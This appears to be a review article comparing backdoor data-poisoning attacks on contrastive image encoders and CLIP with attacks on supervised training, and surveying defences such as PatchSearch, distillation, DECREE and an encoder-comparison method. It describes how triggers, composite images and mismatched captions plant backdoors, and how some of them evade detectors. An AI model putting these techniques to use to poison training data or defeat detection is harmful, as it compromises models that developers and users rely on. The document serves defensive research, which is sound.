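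Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 works on keeping data out of models or removing it afterwards in *SoK*, and concluded that current methods "do not reliably prevent unauthorized learning". In their supervised tests on 100 ImageNet classes, three of six kinds of noise left a standard network with 47 to 57 per cent accuracy, compared with 63 per cent on clean data. Protection is also difficult because the owner has to choose the noise before publishing a picture, while a collector can keep the copy and try new training methods on it for years.

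## The same backdoors under supervised and contrastive training

Success rates for the same contrastive attack differ so much between papers that a comparison with supervised training must first establish which attacks work for researchers who didn't invent them. In 2026, Dai and colleagues tested six attacks, none of them their own, under the same conditions. On CIFAR-10, they poisoned 1 per cent of the training images, with trucks as the target class. They trained a ResNet-18, a small and widely used image network, for 600 passes through the data with each of SimCLR, MoCo v2, BYOL and SimSiam. They then tried four of the attacks on ImageNet-100.

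The table compares their success rates with those that each attack's inventors reported. The ranges cover different training methods, and a dash means there is no comparable figure.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, inventors | CIFAR-10, Dai and colleagues | ImageNet-100, inventors | ImageNet-100, Dai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedEncoder | – | about 10% | – | – |
| CorruptEncoder | – | about 10% | 96% | – |
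| Patch on target class | – | 13–39% | 9–29% | near chance |
| CTRL | 62–85% | 10–98% | 20–39% | near chance |
| BLTO | 85–95% | 91–93% | 96–100% | about 80% |
| Noisy Alignment | 73–86% | 88–100% | 65–97% | 85–100% |

Only BLTO and Noisy Alignment worked with every method on both datasets. Noisy Alignment did better than in its inventors' tests, even though it used about a fifth as many poisoned images on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, CTRL failed only with MoCo v2. With the three methods its inventors had tested, it succeeded at least as often as they had reported.

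### Why some attacks failed

PoisonedEncoder and CorruptEncoder stayed at chance with all four methods. Dai and colleagues argue that both attacks assume the training data contains no images from the target class. But the clean truck images in the training data can't fully explain the failures, because Noisy Alignment, which also uses composite images, succeeded despite them.

The ratio of poisoned images to clean images of the target class may matter more. CorruptEncoder uses about 650 composites for about 1,300 clean images, whereas CIFAR-10 has 5,000 trucks for the 500 poisoned images. CorruptEncoder also takes its target objects from only three pictures, while Noisy Alignment uses hundreds.

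The original form of PoisonedEncoder targets specific pictures, while a variant uses a trigger. In the paper that introduced CTRL, Li and colleagues also measured chance-level success for PoisonedEncoder on three datasets, and they explain that an attack on specific pictures doesn't generalise to every picture with a trigger. Dai and colleagues describe only the original form, so their result may be weak evidence about the variant, which worked when its inventors tested it.

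The patch and CTRL failed on ImageNet-100, and both the larger pictures and weak encoders may have contributed. When an encoder groups a class poorly, pictures with the trigger have no clear region of feature space to join. Dai and colleagues' clean ImageNet-100 encoders classified only 32 to 51 per cent of pictures correctly. The patch did work on Chen and colleagues' encoders, which reached 66 to 80 per cent.

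One set of results is hard to reconcile with the high success rates. If 85 per cent of triggered pictures fall into the target class, two chosen at random should get the same label at least 72 per cent of the time, whereas two clean pictures from 100 classes rarely do. Yet when Dai and colleagues trained separate classifiers on their ImageNet-100 encoders, Noisy Alignment's trigger raised the rate of matching labels by at most one percentage point. The probabilities behind those labels did become much more similar, by 0.19 to 0.85 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. That fits a strong backdoor, so they may have miscalculated the rate of matching labels.

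An attack too weak to control the label can still detectably change a model's outputs. Dai and colleagues propose that dataset owners plant weak backdoors on purpose, then check whether someone else's model gives unusually similar outputs for pictures with the trigger. To test whether the effect lasts, they trained new classifiers for STL-10 and ImageNette (ten ImageNet classes) on the poisoned CIFAR-10 encoders. BLTO's effect on the classifiers' probabilities grew, while CTRL's shrank by more than half with the three methods on which it had worked.

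### The same images, with and without labels

*On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks* compares supervised and contrastive training. Li and colleagues added CTRL's repeating pattern to 1 per cent of the training images, all from one class, and trained ResNet-18 networks with and without labels. They left the labels correct, so the supervised version is a clean-label attack.

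They also tested two other supervised attacks. One used a patch on correctly labeled images. The other used a trigger that varies from image to image. They added it to images of all classes and gave those images false labels, because this kind of trigger had worked poorly with correct ones. The table gives success rates, with accuracy on clean images in brackets.

| Training and attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
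|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, pattern, correct labels | 66.7% (82.1%) | 99.7% (51.4%) | 98.4% (52.3%) |
| Supervised, patch, correct labels | 31.5% (81.4%) | 83.7% (48.3%) | 84.2% (52.7%) |
| Supervised, varying trigger, false labels | 99.2% (81.2%) | 96.4% (50.1%) | 98.2% (55.3%) |
| SimCLR, pattern | 98.3% (82.1%) | 98.1% (44.2%) | 42.4% (47.8%) |
| BYOL, pattern | 61.5% (85.6%) | 82.5% (54.5%) | 45.1% (49.4%) |
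| MoCo, pattern | 89.1% (81.7%) | 88.8% (46.7%) | 48.1% (44.3%) |

On CIFAR-10, the backdoor pattern worked better with SimCLR and MoCo than with supervised training. On ImageNet-100, it almost always worked when training used labels, but less than half the time when it didn't.

The supervised attacks probably did better on the datasets with more classes partly because of how the poison was distributed. On CIFAR-10, 90% of the target-class images carry no trigger, so the network has to learn what the object looks like, and the trigger then adds little to its ability to predict the label. On the other two datasets, every image with the target label has the trigger and no other image does, so a network can predict the label from the trigger alone.

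The drop in the attack's success under contrastive training from CIFAR-100 to ImageNet-100 remains unexplained. Both datasets had 100 classes with 500 training images each, and the attacker poisoned the whole target class. The encoders were also about equally accurate, so weak encoders don't explain the drop. The images differ, possibly in size. Li and colleagues cite Tiny ImageNet as the source of their ImageNet-100, which suggests images 64 pixels wide instead of CIFAR's 32, but they don't test whether size is the cause.

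The MoCo result on CIFAR-10 conflicts with that of Dai and colleagues, who found the same kind of pattern useless against MoCo v2. One possible reason is that Li and colleagues had left blur out of training when they introduced CTRL. The two groups' results on BYOL are much closer, at 61.5 and about 66 per cent.

To make the comparison fair, Li and colleagues chose training lengths that gave the networks similar clean accuracy. They trained the supervised networks for 20 passes through the data and the contrastive ones for 500. As a result, the supervised networks stopped well short of their usual accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is above 90 per cent. The rates for fully trained networks could be higher or lower.

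The patch allows a second comparison on CIFAR-10, since both kinds of training used the same patched images. With labels, the patch succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time. Without labels, it succeeded between 33 and 57 per cent of the time across two sets of runs with SimCLR, BYOL and MoCo. One of the MoCo results may be listed under the wrong method, because its 53.1 per cent success and 80.6 per cent clean accuracy are identical to the SimSiam figures in the paper that introduced CTRL. The other five results still show no advantage for the attacker from labels.

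### How quickly the poison is learned

Li and colleagues also recorded the average loss of poisoned and clean images during training. In supervised training, the loss of the poisoned images fell much faster than that of the clean images. With the pattern and the patch, it dropped almost to zero within the first few passes through the data. In contrastive training, the two losses fell at nearly the same pace on all three datasets, although the poisoned images had a slightly lower loss on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100.

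Their explanation is that a supervised network learns two separate tasks, the trigger from the poisoned images and the objects from the clean ones, and the trigger is easier to learn. A contrastive encoder has to learn both the trigger and the object from each poisoned image, because the object links the image to its class. Results with stronger triggers support this account, since a very strong trigger still works in supervised training but fails in contrastive training.

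However, the loss curves are weaker evidence than they look, because the two losses have different ranges. A supervised loss can fall to zero for an image that the network classifies with full confidence. SimCLR's loss can't, at the settings used here. A batch of 512 images gives each view 1,022 negatives, and the temperature was 0.5. If the negatives have a similarity of 0, the loss is

$$-\log\frac{e^{s^{+}/0.5}}{e^{s^{+}/0.5}+1022}$$

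where $s^{+}$ is the similarity of the two views. For a perfect match this is 4.94, and for a similarity of 0.8 it is 5.33. An encoder that can't tell any images apart has a loss of 6.93. Even if the trigger made every poisoned image match perfectly, its loss would therefore be only slightly lower than that of an ordinary, well-matched image.

Two results support the explanation better than the SimCLR curves do. In BYOL, which has no negatives and whose loss can fall to zero, poisoned and clean images still improved at a similar pace. Li and colleagues also trained a backdoored SimCLR encoder further with labels, using 50 clean images of each class and 50 poisoned images of the target class. Once training used labels, the loss again fell much faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones.

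Some defences for supervised training search for images that the network learns unusually fast, and without labels this signal largely disappears.

### One cluster or two

The learned representations also differ. In Li and colleagues' two-dimensional plots for CIFAR-10, the poisoned images and the clean images of the target class formed separate clusters in the supervised network, although both had the same label. In the contrastive encoders, the two groups overlapped. The neighbour counts described earlier are consistent with the plots. The overlap also appeared with a patch instead of the pattern, and with three other networks in place of ResNet-18.

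The separation under supervised training is less surprising for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, where the attacker poisoned the whole target class. The network never trained on a clean image of that class, so nothing in its training pushed it to group clean and poisoned images together. But the contrastive encoders weren't trained on clean images of the class either, and they still placed the two groups together. The poisoned images show the object, so an encoder that learns to recognise it can place clean images of the same object nearby.

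Replacing the final layer should weaken a supervised backdoor if the backdoor depends on that layer giving two distant clusters the same label. A contrastive backdoor should survive because it lies in the representation. An experiment by Li and colleagues tests this, although they designed it to find out whether training a new classifier removes a backdoor. They trained networks on a poisoned version of one CIFAR dataset, then fitted a classifier for the other. Because the two datasets have different classes, they measured how much the trigger lowered accuracy.

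| Training of the encoder | CIFAR-10 encoder, CIFAR-100 classifier: clean accuracy | Points lost with trigger | CIFAR-100 encoder, CIFAR-10 classifier: clean accuracy | Points lost with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 15.1% | 7.9 | 46.7% | 32.4 |
| SimCLR | 30.1% | 26.2 | 53.3% | 35.2 |
| BYOL | 32.1% | 23.4 | 60.7% | 44.3 |
| MoCo | 28.3% | 23.6 | 55.7% | 41.4 |

The prediction holds for encoders trained on CIFAR-10, where the trigger removed about half of the supervised network's accuracy and 73 to 87 per cent of the contrastive encoders'. For encoders trained on CIFAR-100, the trigger removed about the same share from both: 69 per cent of the supervised network's accuracy and 66 to 74 per cent of the contrastive encoders'. A supervised backdoor can therefore also be stored in the representation and persist when the classifier is replaced. The contrastive encoders generally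 transferred better, so they had more accuracy to lose.

The classifier assigned most of the triggered images to a single wrong class. An attacker who doesn't know the later task can still cause consistent errors, but can't choose the class.

### Patch poisons with correct labels

Chen and colleagues also compared supervised and contrastive training using the kind of poison Saha and colleagues had introduced, a patch on about half the images of one class. They trained the supervised networks on these images with their correct labels. The attack succeeded against the supervised networks 24.8 per cent of the time on ImageNet-100, less often than with any of the four contrastive methods, but 80.9 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, more often than with any of them.

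Li and colleagues had found the opposite for supervised training, where the patch was weak on CIFAR-10 and strong on ImageNet-100. A difference in the share of target-class images that carry the patch could explain the conflict.

| Test | Share of target class with patch | Supervised success | Contrastive success |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues | 10% | 31.5% | 33–57% |
| CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues | about 50% | 80.9% | 40–69% |
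| ImageNet-100, Chen and colleagues | about 50% | 24.8% | 34–70% |
| ImageNet-100, Li and colleagues | 100% | 84.2% | – |

Within each dataset, the supervised attack did better in the test that poisoned more of the target class. This fits the idea that clean images of the target class weaken a clean-label attack by letting the model learn the class without the trigger. But the tests also differed in other ways. For example, the patch was 5 pixels wide in one CIFAR-10 test and 8 in the other. The share of the class that was poisoned also can't explain why poisoning half of it gave 80.9 per cent on one dataset and 24.8 on the other.

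A patch may work better without labels when many clean images of the class remain. A supervised network that already recognises the object gains little from the patch. A contrastive encoder also has to distinguish each image from others, or at least match two views of the same image, and a patch helps with that however well the encoder recognises the object.

These results don't show that either kind of training is more vulnerable in general. Li and colleagues concluded from the CTRL attack that the two are "comparably vulnerable", which is roughly right for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-100, supervised training was about twice as vulnerable to the same pattern but less vulnerable to the half-class patch. The difference is clearer for availability poisoning, where He and colleagues found that noise designed for supervised training mostly fails without labels.

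An attacker who can falsify labels is probably in the strongest position. In the matched comparison, the false-label attack succeeded at least 96 per cent of the time on every dataset, while success rates for the clean-label attacks ranged from 31.5 to 99.7 per cent. But the false-label attack also used a different trigger, which Li and colleagues describe as produced by a separate network while the classifier trains. Producing the trigger this way gives the attacker more control than adding images to a dataset does. A cleaner test of the effect of false labels would change only the labels and keep the same patch and number of images.

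### Captions as labels

Image-text training falls between the two. CLIP, the best-known example, has one encoder for images and another for text. A contrastive loss pulls each image towards its own caption and pushes it away from the captions of other images. To classify a picture, CLIP compares it with sentences such as "a photo of a dog" and picks the closest. The loss resembles SimCLR's, but CLIP pairs each image with text, which an attacker may be able to write.

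Carlini and Terzis exploited this in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (2021). They put a patch on images of various things and gave the images captions that named the target class. The backdoor required poisoning only 300 of three million captioned images, or 0.01 per cent. That share is 50 to 100 times smaller than in the usual image-only experiments, although those poison only about 500 to 650 images. Making the model misclassify one particular picture took about three poisoned images.

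Researchers disagree about whether backdooring image-text contrastive learning is the same kind of attack as backdooring image-only learning. *Backdoor Attacks on Multi-modal Contrastive Learning* (2026), a review, treats it as the groundwork for later attacks such as BLTO and finds the same weakness across different kinds of data. Dai and colleagues, who liken captions to labels, consider it easier than poisoning images alone. Both views have some merit. As in image-only learning, training merges the trigger with its target by matching pairs, but the attacker can specify the pair directly and doesn't need random crops to create it.

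Chen and colleagues measured how much a mismatched caption helps a backdoor attack. They trained CLIP on 50,000 captioned images and poisoned 250 of them, which is 0.5 per cent of the data, although the paper gives 0.05. In a setup resembling clean-label poisoning, where the images and captions both belonged to the target class, the attack succeeded 87.1 per cent of the time. In one resembling dirty-label poisoning, where the triggered images showed other things but had captions of the target class, it succeeded every time. The difference was only 13 points, so captions helped the attacker even when they were accurate.

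The ranking of the attacks changes too. When Chen and colleagues put poisons designed for image-only training into CLIP's data, the simple patch succeeded 99.9 per cent of the time, compared with 91.3 per cent for Noisy Alignment. In image-only training on ImageNet-100, Noisy Alignment had been stronger with every method. This is probably because its composites work by separating the trigger and the object into different crops of one image. CLIP pairs each image with a caption instead of another crop, so the separation serves no purpose, and the second picture in the composite may only distract from the trigger.

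An attacker can mismatch images and captions without editing the captions. Someone who buys an expired web domain can pick links whose captions mention a dog and put triggered pictures of other things there. This mismatch doesn't help the attacker when training uses only the images.

### From small tests to current encoders

Dai et al. and Chen et al. both mention DINOv2 as an example of a modern encoder trained on huge image collections, but their own image-only experiments used CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100, mostly with ResNet-18. *Erasing Self-Supervised Learning Backdoor by Cluster Activation Masking* (2023) used ImageNet-100 and STL-10.

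Other experiments used a larger training set or a transformer, the kind of network that DINOv2 uses, but not both. Saha and colleagues poisoned the full ImageNet, and Tejankar and colleagues backdoored a transformer trained on ImageNet-100. DINOv2's successor, DINOv3, learned from about 1,300 times as many images as the full ImageNet contains. At the 1 per cent rate used in the two main comparisons, an attacker would have to supply about 17 million of those images.

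For image-text training, Chen and colleagues came closer to current models by taking the finished encoders of CLIP and SigLIP, a later model of the same kind, and training them further on poisoned data. The backdoor succeeded 100 per cent of the time with CLIP and 99 per cent with SigLIP. An encoder that has already learned from a web-scale collection can therefore still pick up a backdoor from a small poisoned dataset. This risk matters most to developers who adapt a public encoder with data they have gathered themselves. It differs from the risk of poison in the original collection, where a few hundred poisoned images would be outnumbered by hundreds of millions of clean ones.

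## What defenders can do without labels

A defence needs a measurable difference between poisoned and clean images, or between a backdoored encoder and a clean one. Many supervised defences detect poisoning by finding images that the network learns unusually fast or places in a separate cluster. Entanglement weakens both signs in contrastive training. To test how much this matters, Li and colleagues ran supervised defences on CIFAR-10 networks trained with and without labels, mostly using CTRL's repeating pattern.

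### Supervised defences on contrastive encoders

Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL) sets aside the images whose loss falls fastest early in training, then makes the network unlearn them. The table shows how many of the poisoned images ABL caught when they made up 1 per cent of the training set.

| Share of training images set aside | Poison caught, supervised | Poison caught, contrastive |
|---|---|---|
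| 1% | 92.8% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 99.4% | 39.6% |
| 10% | 99.8% | 56.0% |
| 20% | 99.8% | 63.6% |

At the 1 per cent setting, ABL caught 12 of the 500 poisoned images in the contrastive case, where a random choice would catch about 5. This fits the loss curves described earlier, which fell at about the same pace for poisoned and clean images. The loss still carries some signal, since at 5 per cent ABL caught about eight times as many poisoned images as a random choice would. But about 300 poisoned images remained, and CTRL has worked with fewer.

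Other defences look for a class that contains two clusters. One, the statistical contamination analyser (SCAn), models each representation as a class average plus ordinary variation, then checks whether two groups describe a class better than one. This requires labels, which the trainer of a contrastive encoder doesn't have. Even with labels, SCAn caught fewer poisoned images when it used the contrastive encoder's representations.

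| Clean images wrongly flagged | Pattern, supervised | Pattern, SimCLR | Patch, supervised | Patch, SimCLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 63.0% | 28.0% | 51.5% | 28.4% |
| 1% | 66.5% | 28.0% | 71.8% | 63.3% |
| 2% | 68.0% | 28.0% | 85.5% | 76.7% |

Entanglement explains the result for the pattern, because SCAn can't separate two overlapping groups. For the patch, most of the gap disappears if the defender accepts a few more false alarms. The patch was also the weaker attack on contrastive encoders, so patched images may overlap less with the target class.

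Activation clustering, a simpler version of the same idea, gave the target class a lower suspicion score than some clean classes.

Fine-pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them. In the supervised network, removing about 240 neurons from the last layer before the classifier eliminated the backdoor with an acceptable loss of accuracy. In the contrastive encoders, clean accuracy fell along with the attack's success, and stopping the attack meant removing almost every neuron, probably because the neurons that respond to the trigger also help to recognise the target class.

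A defender can also inspect a classifier once someone has built it on the encoder. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign other images to that class. It flags a possible backdoor if one class needs a much smaller pattern than the rest (an anomaly index above 2). For the patch, the index was 4.57 with supervised training and 1.09 with contrastive training. For CTRL's pattern, it was 1.47 and 0.72, so Neural Cleanse typically missed that backdoor even in the supervised network. Entanglement can't fully explain that failure. Li and colleagues attribute it to the type of trigger and the heavy augmentation, which make it hard to reconstruct a stable pattern.

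STRIP overlays other pictures on an input and flags the input if the classifier's prediction hardly changes, since a trigger should determine the prediction regardless of the overlay. On the contrastive encoder, it caught 1.1 per cent of triggered images and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of clean ones, no better than guessing. Li and colleagues again attribute this to entanglement, because overlays should affect the predictions for triggered and clean images similarly when their representations are similar.

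One supervised defence, backdoor defence via decoupling, relies on contrastive training. It first trains the network without labels, so that false labels can't teach it to group poisoned images together. It then fits a classifier and discards the images about which the classifier is least confident. An attack designed for contrastive learning creates the backdoor during the first step. The classifier was about as confident on poisoned images as on clean ones, so low confidence did little to identify the poisoned images.

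### Tight clusters and sensitive channels

Triggered images can overlap with the target class but still differ from it in density. In a SimCLR encoder, Li and colleagues found that triggered images lay much closer to one another than images of any ordinary class did. Contrastive training itself produces this density because the shared trigger makes the images alike. Their method removes the densest clusters from the training set and trains a new encoder on the rest. The defender must choose the minimum cluster size.

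| Poisoning rate | Smallest cluster | Poison removed | Poisoned images left | Clean images removed | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 30 | 96.6% | 17 | 10.2% | 13.3% |
| 1% | 100 | 80.1% | 100 | 0.4% | 43.8% |
| 5% | 30 | 98.8% | 30 | 9.8% | 19.9% |
| 5% | 100 | 97.8% | 55 | 0.4% | 59.8% |

The filter has to catch nearly all the poison, because in the last row the 55 poisoned images that remained, about 0.1 per cent of the data, were enough for a strong backdoor. A slower clustering algorithm caught 99.6 per cent of the poison at the 1 per cent rate and removed no clean images, but it took an hour and a half instead of ten seconds. On web data, ordinary near-duplicates would also form dense clusters, so the filter might remove more clean images.

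Li and colleagues also tried pruning channels using only the network's weights. Their method calculates an upper limit on how much each channel can amplify a change in its input, and removes the channels with unusually high limits. This lowered CTRL's success rate to 14.3 per cent and left clean accuracy at 80.4 per cent. The cut-off has to fall in a much narrower range than for a supervised network, and their way of choosing it requires labelled images to measure accuracy. After a badly set density filter left the attack's success rate at 43.8 per cent, pruning the retrained encoder reduced it to 12.6 per cent.

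### Searching the training set for a patch

PatchSearch, by Tejankar and colleagues, needs neither labels nor clean images. It works as follows:

1. Train an encoder on the suspect data and sort the images into 1,000 clusters by their representations.
2. In an image, find the square region that most influences which cluster the image belongs to.
3. Paste that square onto 1,000 other images and count how many move to the first image's cluster. An ordinary piece of a dog moves few of them, while a trigger moves many.
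4. Score two random images per cluster, drop the quarter of clusters with the lowest scores, and repeat until none are left. This requires scoring only about 6 per cent of the dataset.
5. Train a small classifier to recognise the 20 most suspicious squares, and remove every image in which it detects one.

PatchSearch uses clusters in place of classes. Entanglement helps it, because an encoder that groups images by their trigger produces clusters for the search to find. With BYOL on ImageNet-100, PatchSearch found 98 per cent of the poisoned images. About 40 per cent of the images it removed were clean, but it removed only about 1,100 in all.

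Tejankar and colleagues compared it with i-CutMix, an augmentation that pastes a piece of another training image into each picture. The table gives false positives for the target class at a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, with accuracy on ordinary images in brackets.

| Method | No defence | i-CutMix | PatchSearch | Both | Clean encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v3 | 1,709 (70.6%) | 242 (75.6%) | 40 (70.2%) | 19 (75.2%) | 27 (70.5%) |
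| BYOL | 2,080 (66.5%) | 365 (67.0%) | 33 (66.4%) | 23 (66.8%) | 25 (65.7%) |
| MoCo v2 | 703 (50.0%) | 124 (55.4%) | 37 (49.7%) | 29 (55.3%) | 35 (49.7%) |

i-CutMix removed most of the backdoor and also improved accuracy, so a trainer has little reason not to use it. The content of the pasted piece matters. In a test with Rottweilers as the target, pasting pieces of other pictures cut false positives from 1,412 to 268 or fewer, while pasting black boxes or random noise left them above 1,300. Tejankar and colleagues think that pieces of real pictures force the encoder to use the whole image instead of one small region.

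PatchSearch works better when the attack is more effective. The backdoor in MoCo v2 was too weak for it to detect, so for the MoCo v2 results Tejankar and colleagues first cleaned the data with MoCo-v3, which is more vulnerable. A defender can likewise search the data with one encoder and deploy another.

The method assumes a patch smaller than the objects in the picture, and composite images seem to defeat it. When Chen and colleagues ran it against Noisy Alignment on MoCo v2, it removed 38,710 images, roughly 30 per cent of the dataset, but caught only 46 per cent of the poisoned images. The attack still succeeded 61 per cent of the time, and 77 per cent with SimSiam. Noisy Alignment uses the same kind of patch, so the composite layout is probably the cause. A composite also contains a clean picture of the target class, and the search may select part of that picture instead of the trigger.

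### Copying the encoder without the trigger

Saha and colleagues proposed a defence that doesn't have to find the poison at all. In distillation, a new "student" encoder learns to imitate the backdoored "teacher" on images that the defender knows to be clean. For each image $x$, the method compares the teacher's representation $T(x)$ and the student's $S(x)$ with the teacher's representations of a set of reference images, $a_1$ to $a_n$. It turns the similarities into two sets of proportions and trains the student to make them agree:

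$$p_i = \frac{e^{T(x)\cdot a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{T(x)\cdot a_j/\tau}}, \qquad q_i = \frac{e^{S(x)\cdot a_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S(x)\cdot a_j/\tau}}, \qquad \text{minimise } \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The student model learns which images the teacher model represents as similar. Its training images don't contain the trigger, so it isn't trained to copy the teacher's response to it. Entanglement between the trigger and the class doesn't prevent this, because the defender doesn't try to separate them.

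The table compares distillation with PatchSearch for MoCo v2 on ImageNet-100, after an attacker had poisoned every image of the target class.

| Defence | Clean images needed, as a share of the dataset | Accuracy on ordinary images | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| Distillation | 25% | 44.6% | 38 |
| Distillation | 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| Distillation | 5% | 32.1% | 54 |
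| PatchSearch | 0% | 49.4% | 50 |

Distillation with only 5 per cent of the data removed the backdoor, but the encoder lost more than a third of its accuracy. A quarter of ImageNet-100 is about 32,000 pictures, which someone would have to check or obtain from a trusted source. However, distillation requires no assumptions about the trigger. It also reduced the success rate of the Noisy Alignment attack to below 1 per cent, again with a large loss of accuracy.

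### Inspecting a finished encoder

Many developers download an encoder and never see its training data. They could run Neural Cleanse on a classifier they build on it, but this can find a backdoor only if the target is one of the classifier's classes. *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (Feng, Tao and colleagues, 2023) shows this with an encoder whose backdoor targets the digit one. Neural Cleanse gave an anomaly index of 2.18 for a classifier of house numbers, but only 1.23 and 1.49 for classifiers of everyday objects and traffic signs built on the same encoder.

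Their own detector, DECREE, examines the encoder directly. It looks for the smallest patch that gives all pictures nearly the same representation. Let $t$ be the pattern and $m$ a mask that sets how much of each pixel the pattern replaces, from 0 to 1. DECREE then solves

$$\min_{m,\,t}\; \|m\|_1 \quad \text{such that the average of } \cos\big(f(x_m),\, f(x'_m)\big) \text{ is at least } 0.99$$

where $x_m = (1-m)\,x + m\,t$ is picture $x$ with the patch, and $x'_m$ is another picture with the same patch. In a clean encoder, the patch has to cover much of the picture to make everything look alike. A backdoored encoder already has a small region to which the trigger sends every picture, so a small patch is enough. In one example, the true trigger raised the average similarity of CIFAR-10 pictures from 0.24 to 0.99 in the backdoored encoder, and only from 0.22 to 0.29 in a clean one. DECREE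 reports a backdoor if the patch is smaller than a tenth of the maximum size.

Feng and colleagues tested DECREE on 444 encoders. It detected 330 of the 333 backdoored encoders and wrongly identified 2 of the 111 clean ones as backdoored. In a timing test, it took 15 to 20 seconds per encoder. DECREE needs a small sample of the training images or a substitute, and STL-10 images worked as a substitute for encoders trained on CIFAR-10.

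For the image-only attacks, though, Feng and colleagues tested DECREE only on backdoors that worked at least 99 per cent of the time, which data poisoning rarely achieves. They acknowledge that DECREE may miss stealthier attacks and triggers spread over the whole picture. An attacker who controls training can also evade it by keeping triggered pictures less alike, although in their test this lowered the attack's success from 99.9 to 69.9 per cent.

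*SSL-Cleanse* (2023) also reconstructs a trigger from the encoder's representations, without labels or a later task. It then trains the encoder to unlearn the trigger.

*DeDe* (2024) checks individual inputs while the encoder is in use. It trains a decoder, a network that rebuilds a picture from its representation. If the encoder gives a picture of a cat with the trigger the representation of a dog, the rebuilt picture looks quite unlike the input, and DeDe flags the input. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or how the attacker planted it.

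### Detection on larger images

Chen and colleagues tested these detectors on three attacks. The table gives the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the detector rates a backdoored encoder (for DECREE) or a triggered picture (for DeDe) as more suspicious than a clean one. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Detector | Attack | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DECREE | BadEncoder | 1.00 | 0.52 |
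| DECREE | Patch on target class | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| DECREE | Noisy Alignment | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| DeDe | BadEncoder | 0.93 | 0.67 |
| DeDe | Patch on target class | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| DeDe | Noisy Alignment | 0.87 | 0.58 |

Both detectors did much worse on ImageNet-100. DECREE's AUC was 0.31, which means it usually scored clean encoders as more suspicious than backdoored ones. On CIFAR-10, SCAn always identified the class that Noisy Alignment had targeted, though it caught under a third of the poisoned images. It never identified the targeted class on ImageNet-100.

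Chen and colleagues attribute the decline to the larger number of dimensions. A 224-pixel-wide ImageNet picture has 49 times as many pixel values as a CIFAR-10 picture, which gives DECREE many more ways to find a small patch that also confuses a clean encoder. But image size can't be the only reason, because DECREE correctly classified all the ImageNet encoders in Feng and colleagues' own test, which used a larger network. Chen and colleagues' BadEncoder backdoors were also slightly weaker, at 94 to 98 per cent success, which may have contributed.

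The strength of the attack also affects detection on small images. A weak backdoor can escape a detector and still cause thousands of errors. On CIFAR-10, DECREE detected Noisy Alignment but not the ordinary patch attack, while SSL-Cleanse missed both attacks but detected BadEncoder. DECREE depends on triggered images clustering tightly, and Dai and colleagues measured much tighter clustering with Noisy Alignment than with the patch attack.

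Supervised detectors sometimes work, however. Beatrix, which examines correlations between a network's features, reached an AUC of 0.99 against Noisy Alignment on CIFAR-10 when it had access to a clean subset containing 5 per cent of the data.

### Comparing encoders with each other

A more recent defence benefits from large-scale training rather than being hindered by it. *The Platonic Defense* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that large encoders trained separately tend to agree on which pictures are alike. If a suspect encoder places a picture among dogs while two trusted encoders place it among cats, something is probably wrong.

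The defender runs each picture through the suspect encoder and the trusted ones, by default DINOv2 and the image half of SigLIP2. An additional network takes all the representations and outputs an "energy", a score that should be low when they match. It learns from clean pictures, using matched examples, where every representation comes from the same picture, and mismatched ones, where the suspect encoder's representation comes from a different picture. A second version of the network learns to repair the suspect encoder's representation by removing noise from it, with the trusted representations as a guide. It can then move the representation of a cat picture containing the trigger back towards those of other cat pictures.

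The paper proves that, for an ideal energy $E$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{mismatched}}[E] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{matched}}[E] \;\ge\; I(Z_s; Z_r)$$

where $I(Z_s; Z_r)$ is the mutual information between the suspect encoder's representations and the trusted ones. The more the encoders have in common, the easier it is to notice a mismatch. The proof covers pictures mismatched at random, though, and an attacker can choose a target close to the original. A backdoor that turns Dobermans into Rottweilers would probably be harder to notice than one that turns cats into trucks.

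Repairing the representations reduced average attack success from 99.18 to 3.43 per cent in tests of seven attacks, including the patch, CTRL, BLTO and Noisy Alignment, on a transformer trained on ImageNet. Accuracy rose from 0.6 to 66.5 per cent on triggered pictures and rose slightly, to 77.5 per cent, on ordinary ones. Under the paper's threat model, the attacker can control training, and the backdoors tested were much stronger than the same attacks usually produce through poisoned data alone. The results therefore don't show how well the method handles weak backdoors, which were a problem for DECREE.

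The method depends on its trusted encoders being clean. Chen and colleagues tested it with four trusted encoders, assuming that an attacker had also backdoored some of them. The attack never succeeded when only DINOv2 or one of two others was compromised, but it succeeded 25.7 per cent of the time when only SigLIP2 was compromised, and 70.3 per cent when both SigLIP2 and DINOv2 were. Public encoders may be compromised too, because they also learn from web images that nobody has inspected.

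A defender who has two strong, trusted encoders may not need the suspect one. The defence makes most sense when the suspect encoder can do something the trusted ones can't, such as analyse medical scans, but general-purpose encoders may be unreliable on those images.

### What each defence requires

| Defence | What the defender must have | Clean images needed | Change in clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
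| i-CutMix | Control of training | None | Up 0.5 to 5 points |
| PatchSearch | Training set, and time to train twice | None | Down less than 1 point |
| Density filter | Training set, and time to train twice | None | Down up to 2 points at 1% poison |
| Distillation | Encoder | 5–25% of the training set's size | Down 5.5 to 18 points |
| Channel pruning | Encoder | Labelled images to set the cut-off | Down about 2 to 5 points |
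| DECREE | Encoder | A small sample or a substitute | None, as it only detects |
| Platonic Defense | Encoder's outputs and trusted encoders | Enough to train the extra network | Up slightly |

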